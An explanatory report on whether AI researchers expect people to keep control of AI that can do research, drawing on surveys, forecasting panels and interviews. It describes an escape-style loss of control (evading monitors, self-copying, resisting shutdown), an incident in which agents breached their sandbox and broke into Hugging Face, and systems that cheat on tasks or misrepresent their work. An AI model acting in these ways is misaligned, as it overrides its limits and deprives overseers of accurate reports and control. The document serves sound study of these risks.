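# Do AI researchers expect humans to keep control of AI systems that can do scientific research at human level?

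## What "control" and "human-level research ability" mean, and how close systems are

AI companies are trying to build systems that can do scientific research, and they already use early versions to develop their next models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its competitor Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its research its Claude models do. Some of the best-known AI researchers fear that people will struggle to keep control of systems that can do research as well as a human scientist. Others find this fear far-fetched, either because they doubt that machines will ever be capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

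Asking whether people will keep control of such systems combines three questions: whether and roughly when the systems will exist, whether people will be able to steer and stop them, and whether developers should publish them for anyone to download. A researcher might expect automated scientists within two years and think they will be easy to manage, or think they would be unmanageable but not expect them this century. A forecast of when the systems will arrive therefore doesn't show whether a researcher expects people to control them. The case for or against publishing depends on both capability and control, because releasing a model poses little danger if it can't do much, and a good deal if it is capable and its own makers can't reliably steer it.

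### Research ability

Human-level research ability is the ability to do the work of a competent scientist, from choosing a question to reporting a checked result, without step-by-step human help. A system lacks this ability if it can run any experiment it is given but can't tell which ones are worth running, or if an expert has to redo its results. Many surveys use a higher standard, high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that do every task, including physical work such as plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers.

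Some fields of research would be easier for machines to take over than others. Biologists wait for cells to grow and experimental physicists need instruments, but mathematicians need neither and can check a proof line by line. AI research is closer to mathematics, since a researcher changes some code, trains a model and looks at the score. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect machines to take over AI research before most other work. It happens almost entirely on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies that would profit most from automating it also hold the best data on how people do it. They write that progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark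 of Anthropic, so the prediction comes partly from people who are working to automate AI research.

Most of the debate about control focuses on AI research for another reason: a system that excels at it produces better AI systems, which can then take over more of the research. A system that excels at biology produces medicines or pathogens but does not improve AI. Automating AI research means having AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. If this rapidly compressed years of progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Whether that would happen depends partly on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. Once AI research is fully automated, progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same pace if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

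### Control and its loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesises the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. They define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

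Because the definition refers to "anyone's" control, it excludes a model that a thief steals and uses to rob banks. The owner has lost the model, but the thief still directs it, so the case counts as misuse. The definition also excludes ordinary malfunction. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that produced blackmail threats against a user. This was misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, but the developer still controlled the chatbot. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely. Oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it, can keep one from leading to the other.

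People can lose control of AI systems in different ways. Most readers will picture an escape, in which a system evades its monitors, copies itself somewhere its developer can't reach, and resists attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control. They call it passive when people come to rely on AI systems for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. For example, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) might write a laboratory's code, test it and recommend it for approval, while staff approve changes they no longer understand. The staff can still shut the agents down, but they don't know when they should. Their report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, but a researcher who gives a probability of "loss of control" may mean either.

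A loss of control can also be temporary. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents, which were supposed to be working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, had coordinated, accessed the internet without authorisation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the computing service on which it trained its agents and later restored it with heavy restrictions. For a while the agents were outside anyone's control in the everyday sense, but this was not a loss of control by the stricter definition, because regaining control was not "extremely costly". A loss could also be permanent, and Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, while others consider them implausible. "Extremely costly" covers a wide range of cases between these two, and the definition gives no figure for where that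 range begins.

### Weights, open release and internal deployment

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Most leading developers keep them on their own machines and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so that the developer can watch for abuse, add safeguards or withdraw the service. Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them, which makes the model "open-weight". People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because developers tend to withhold the training code and data. Open release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

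The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that only matches one already available may add very little, but the first open model able to do a scientist's work could add a lot.

Developers deploy models internally well before any of that, using them inside the company without offering them to the public. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the systems relevant to automating research internally, and that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The problem of controlling research systems therefore arises inside the company, months or years before anyone has to decide whether to publish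 weights.

### How near current systems are

The evidence public by early November 2026 does not show a system with human-level research ability as defined above, though it does show systems that have become very good at part of the job. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes three levels of responsibility, based on how the company's own staff advance. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on.

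AI systems have improved quickly at the less demanding parts of research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that success rates on a test of reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. In 2025 Ege Erdil, who co-founded a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were very far from doing even fairly simple engineering tasks on their own. That judgement is now out of date, but his claim that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder than automating such tasks has not been disproved.

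OpenAI's claim also concerns the lower levels of research ability. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take an experienced person several days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's target for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

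"Intern" seems a fair word for OpenAI's research agents, though OpenAI judged its own success. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once in over half of the sessions that an AI classifier counted as successes, leaving out sessions with an unclear outcome. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and it concedes that measures such as the amount of code written are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

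Anthropic's figure comes from a scale that Epoch AI, a research organisation, devised to rate how far a task is automated. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. None of it had reached AL5, the level closest to human-level research ability. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involved.

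"Leads" therefore means less than it sounds, and the figure comes from Claude's assessment of its own contribution. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and Slack messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Outsiders can't tell whether this made the figure too high. If the grading stayed consistent, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to dismiss than the 26% figure itself. Anthropic also found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, as Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, which gives a sense of how much people are still needed.

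METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In a May review of earlier evidence, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. From August to October, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest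 model let them work up to 12 times faster. Their estimates concern individual speed, while METR's concerns the pace of the whole company, but the gap is still a good reason to discount employees' impressions.

METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could accelerate further. As METR admits, the study has a serious weakness because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

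These figures measure how much work AI systems do and how fast. Evidence about the quality of the science is thin and mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. But they report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people have to step in because the systems can't complete some tasks. Good benchmark scores also don't always make real work go faster. Misrepresented work matters most for the definition used here, because a competent scientist has to report results that are already checked, not ones that someone else must check from scratch.

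Even GPT-6, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. The same paper mentions tentative extrapolations that AI systems will be automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, within a few months of OpenAI's target. Those extrapolations may well be right about how long a project agents will be able to finish, but a trend in task length can't show whether agents will by then choose projects worth finishing.

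## What surveys and forecasting panels of AI researchers found

No large survey of AI researchers has included a question about whether people will keep control of systems that can do research at human level. The closest question comes from AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, which since 2022 has asked researchers how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. A respondent who gave that answer could still put the chance that people lose control of AI much higher, and the chance that AI kills everyone much lower.

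### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with almost the same questions each time. The respondents are researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The year before, they had written to only half of the authors at two of those conferences. They tested new questions in interviews with researchers and students, registered their analysis plan in advance, and offered participants $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew clearly more responses.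 About 1,600 emails bounced or failed, and 15% of the remaining 18,459 people responded.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, including at most one of three versions of the question about extinction. The general version asked how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The control version only replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, new in 2023, added a time limit of 100 years to the general wording. A separate question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

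AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round | General version | Control version | 100-year version | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
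| 2016 | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | Median 5% |
| 2022 | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Not in the survey | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Only in the pooled result | Only in the pooled result | No figure in Portfolio |

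The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. On the control version in 2023, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

For 2024, Portfolio reports separate results only for the general version of the question, and it pools the answers to all three versions. The 1,489 pooled answers have a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The pooled mean is almost the same as the mean for the general version, so the other two versions together must also have averaged about 18%. The mean for the control version could still have been well above that and the mean for the 100-year version below it, as in 2023.

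Worry among people who publish at these venues probably rose a little from 2023 to the following year. The median on the general version went from 5% to 10%, but people answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. The means moved much less. Pooling the three versions in the same way gives about 16.6% for 2023, against 18.2% a year later.

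### What the control question measures

The control version of the question counts a scenario only if people's inability to control advanced AI systems causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If a researcher expects people to lose control of some systems for two years and then regain it at enormous cost, that would be a loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it would add nothing to the researcher's answer. The answer is therefore a lower bound on the researcher's probability of losing control. The size of the gap depends on how often the researcher thinks such a loss would end in permanent disaster. For example, a researcher who answers 10% and thinks half of all losses of control would end that way must put the probability of losing control at 20%.

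The question also says nothing about what the systems can do. A respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build systems with human-level research ability may give a low number for that reason alone, and still think that people couldn't control such systems if they existed. To separate the two beliefs, write A for the arrival of these systems and C for a catastrophe through lost control:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given no A) × P(no A)

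A researcher might answer 10%, give the systems an 80% chance of arriving, and think that no such catastrophe could happen without them. The last term is then zero, and P(C given A) is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5%. If the researcher also thinks that only half of all losses of control end in catastrophe, the chance of losing control once the systems arrive is 25%. With a 20% chance of arrival instead of 80%, the same answer of 10% would imply a 50% chance of catastrophe given arrival. If weaker systems would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe when the human-level systems don't arrive, the 12.5% in the first case falls to 11.25%.

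Nobody can calculate the overall probability that AI capable of human-level research will arrive and humans will lose control of it from the published medians, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on another. AI Impacts could calculate it for each respondent if it asked them how likely such AI is to arrive and how likely humans would be to lose control of it if it did.

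The AI Impacts survey asks when machines will be able to do research. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and research and write one within 19. It also gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and Portfolio reports that this date moved to 2042 in the 2024 round. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the even-odds date was 2116 in the 2023 round and 2098 in the 2024 round. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ so much.

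The forecast for when AI will be able to write research papers already looks too late. An automated pipeline has written a paper that passed peer review, though only at a conference workshop, where the bar is lower than at the main conference. If respondents expected research ability to arrive later than it will, some may have given low probabilities of catastrophe because the systems seemed so far away, and not because they had much confidence in human control.

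AI Impacts has also asked about an intelligence explosion, but again not about how it would affect people's ability to control AI systems. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct. When asked how likely explosive progress would be within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median respondent said only 20% in all three rounds.

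### Extinction, disempowerment and an odd result

Public accounts of the survey result often leave out disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports. But every version of the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the share is low. The broader wording is more useful for the question of control, because people who survive but can never again decide what happens to them have also lost control for good.

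In the 2022 results, the median probability was 10% for human extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI, but 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent because the first outcome is one case of the second, so it can't be more probable. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between the two groups' answers rather than within any individual's.

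Chance could explain much of the difference between the two versions in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each. The means differed by 4.8 points, about 1.75 times the standard error (the typical size of a gap that random sampling alone would produce). Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twelve. It is a poor explanation for the 2023 difference, when there were many more respondents and the means differed by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. The medians were again 5% and 10%.

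The control question's wording probably pushes answers up. People often judge a detailed story more likely than the bare event it contains, and "human inability to control" describes how the catastrophe would happen, unlike "future AI advances". Some respondents may also have read the question as something like "if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that extinction follows?" Their answers would then be too high as estimates of catastrophe and would no longer set a lower bound on the chance of losing control. AI Impacts doesn't rely on the 10%. It claims only that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more, which holds for every version of the question. That is a sensible reading of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the 10% on the control version should carry less weight than its relevance to the subject suggests.

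### Truthful explanations and the pursuit of power

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also asked about traits that make AI systems harder or easier to control. About 650 people rated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of these respondents, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some would often surprise people. The median respondent gave a roughly even chance (40% to 60%) that some systems could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not.

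Both questions were about "at least some" AI systems. A single power-seeking system would be enough for a yes, so a median below even odds is more reassuring than it first appears. The answers about honest explanations are less reassuring for the same reason. Half of the respondents weren't confident that even a few systems could be trusted to explain themselves, and if a few could, people still might not be able to oversee the others.

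In the survey, 912 respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision process in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely" (10% to 40%), and only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds. OpenAI plans to have its automated researcher that same year. If both the company and the respondents are right, people will have to oversee that system without being able to rely on its explanations.

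Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is a form of misalignment. Some 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

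In the 2024 round, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, according to Portfolio. A larger share, 83%, said the same of AI making it easier to spread false information.

### Objections to the method

Some critics say the survey questions encourage alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported this criticism soon after the 2023 results came out, along with the broader one that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions are written from the standpoint of people who already worry about existential risk.

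AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example, and that the other extinction question comes at the end. This reply addresses the order of the questions better than their wording. Asking people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist does skip over a point that many researchers dispute, but the three extinction questions don't ask for that assumption, and their medians are no lower.

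There is better evidence that wording matters. The 2022 puzzle is one example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another, a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which the median was 2% on a question similar to the one about extremely bad outcomes. The most extreme example is a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. They showed some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

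If AI researchers reacted like that, the headline numbers would mean very little, but AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. People who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who haven't. If comparisons with lightning lowered people's estimates, this group would probably have come across them by now and given lower numbers. The reply convincingly defends the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but it doesn't show that the difference between 5% and 10% means much.

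In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts reached didn't answer its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts points out that the median response rate in a review of 199 surveys was 26%, and that one would expect about 10% for a mailing to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate still leaves room for bias, so AI Impacts' other arguments matter more. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

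The last of these is hard to explain if campaigners produced the result. It doesn't rule out that researchers who find the subject silly stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only about a dozen used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks. Some of the bias that AI Impacts could measure tended to lower the survey's risk estimates, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

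AI Impacts largely concedes the third objection, that few respondents work at the companies building the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the team behind the fourth round thinks it probably under-represents researchers at these companies, because the companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" includes many firms that train nothing near the frontier. The under-representation matters because company researchers have seen systems that nobody else has, and because in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

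Another weakness is the age of the answers, which respondents to the fourth round gave 21 months before publication and about a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Grace and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting, and that the answers vary too widely for most of them to be close to the truth. They suggest treating the forecasts as educated guesses and considering them alongside other evidence.

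### What worries researchers most

Loss of control looks much less prominent in surveys that ask researchers to name their worries instead of giving a probability. A team at University College London ran the largest of these in the summer of 2024, with more than 4,000 researchers taking part. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and they wanted to know whether the rest of the field agrees with those voices. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks.

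The team also asked an open question, quoted in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10% and still name fake videos, which already exist, as their biggest worry. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, the survey's organisers appear to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

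Researchers look more worried in a much smaller survey from October 2026. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is very probably the survey that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of frontier systems and 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

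The Cybernews survey had 103 respondents, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Even if they were a random sample of the field, the margin of error on the 54.9% would be nearly ten percentage points either way, so the survey can't establish that a majority of AI researchers want to slow down.

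In AI Impacts' 2024 survey round, 34% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said faster progress would. The rise from 34% to 54.9% could reflect the events of summer 2026, but it could just as well come from asking different people a different question. With 103 respondents in the later group, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

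Cybernews asked one question that linked research ability to danger. It defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. This is close to full automation of AI research. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a system capable of this would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

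"Major risk" could also cover risks other than loss of control, such as a hostile government controlling a self-improving system. Respondents may also have understood self-improvement loosely. Of those surveyed, 26.2% thought it already exists, although Anthropic rated none of its own research as fully autonomous in August 2026.

When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misalignment. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Playtech and Alliancy report no results from a question about whether people will be able to correct or stop the systems they build.

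### Polls that mention control directly

Two smaller polls are more relevant to the question. In one, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction before 2050, "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future" (in translation). Unlike AI Impacts, the newspaper named loss of control as a separate outcome, though it counted only a permanent loss on the scale of extinction. The answers varied too widely for an average to mean much. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

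The second poll asked directly about loss of control, but it surveyed national security practitioners and policymakers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that they are "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". That is a much stronger statement than anything in the surveys of AI researchers. To a military audience, though, "outside of human control" could simply mean that a system chooses its own targets without a person approving each decision.

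### Expert panels

Surveys collect first impressions, whereas experts in a Delphi study see the group's answers and can revise their own over several rounds, which gives them a chance to correct misunderstandings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results, which cover 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated the likelihood and severity of risks only in the areas they knew. Each expert then chose, from all 24, the three that concerned them most as causes of harm between 2025 and 2030.

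The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). "Dangerous capabilities", the nearest of these leading concerns to loss of control, got 21.6%, the same as the loss of a shared sense of reality. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts had in mind abilities such as deception, manipulation, cyberattack and self-replication. A system would need some of these to escape its developer, but having them doesn't mean that it will, and a person could also misuse such a system, for example to attack a power grid. The study at least suggests that experts looking at the next five years don't treat dangerous capabilities as a fringe concern, since no option was far ahead.

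NDTV also reports that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so this figure measures something different from the 10% in the AI Impacts survey. A single severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale even if every AI system involved did exactly what its users told it to do.

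AI experts may be poor forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same precise questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and scores the answers as events come in. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. On this question, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that people in the field overrate their own technology.

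In late spring 2026, the institute also asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr published in Greek, calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of to predict such things. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

A forecast that counts deaths is easier to score than one about disempowerment, but it measures control less directly. A terrorist could cause the catastrophe by using an obedient model to design a pathogen, without any loss of control over AI. People could also lose control completely without the catastrophe happening, if AI systems took over every important decision but harmed nobody. A forecaster's probability for the catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than their probability of losing control, whereas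 their answer to the AI Impacts question sets a lower bound on the probability of losing control.

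## What researchers say in interviews and in public

In interviews and public statements, researchers give reasons for their views, which a survey answer such as 10% doesn't show. Some of these researchers are people whom the large surveys mostly miss, such as senior staff at the companies that train the most advanced models. But everyone who speaks has chosen to, and some have money or a reputation at stake.

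### Interviews with 25 researchers

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a less demanding standard than full automation of AI research.

The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, agreed to take part. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through workshops at large machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts or through earlier interviewees, whom they had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven interviewees worked at a frontier company, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were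 academics, including five PhD students, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

People who find the subject silly had little reason to spend an hour being interviewed about it. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, funded the study and supplied some of the contacts, which probably tilted the sample further towards people who take the risks seriously. Field and his co-authors did look for dissenters, and they do not claim to know what the field as a whole believes.

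Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with the resulting models, and what risks and remedies the interviewee saw. They promised anonymity and let people review their quotes before publication. They had no set question about whether people would keep control of such systems, so the subject came up only when interviewees talked about risks in general.

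Field sorted the transcripts into themes on his own. To chart the interviewees' positions, the team had Claude read one transcript at a time and choose a category or mark the position as unclear. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the themes the same way, so a difference of one or two between counts means little.

Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 transcripts, Field found a fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. This is the study's closest finding to the question of control, but the category would include both someone who thinks legislators are too slow and someone who expects researchers to lose control of a system they have built.

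Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts, on technical grounds, about explosive growth. At least eight of them must also have voiced the fear of falling behind. The two views are compatible, because even steady progress could be too fast for the people who have to test and regulate the results.

Interviewees' doubts were mostly about bottlenecks. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so there is no good way to train a model to find one. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to throw out the bad ones. Despite these doubts, only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves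 recursively.

### Why company and academic researchers disagree

Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Some academics were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

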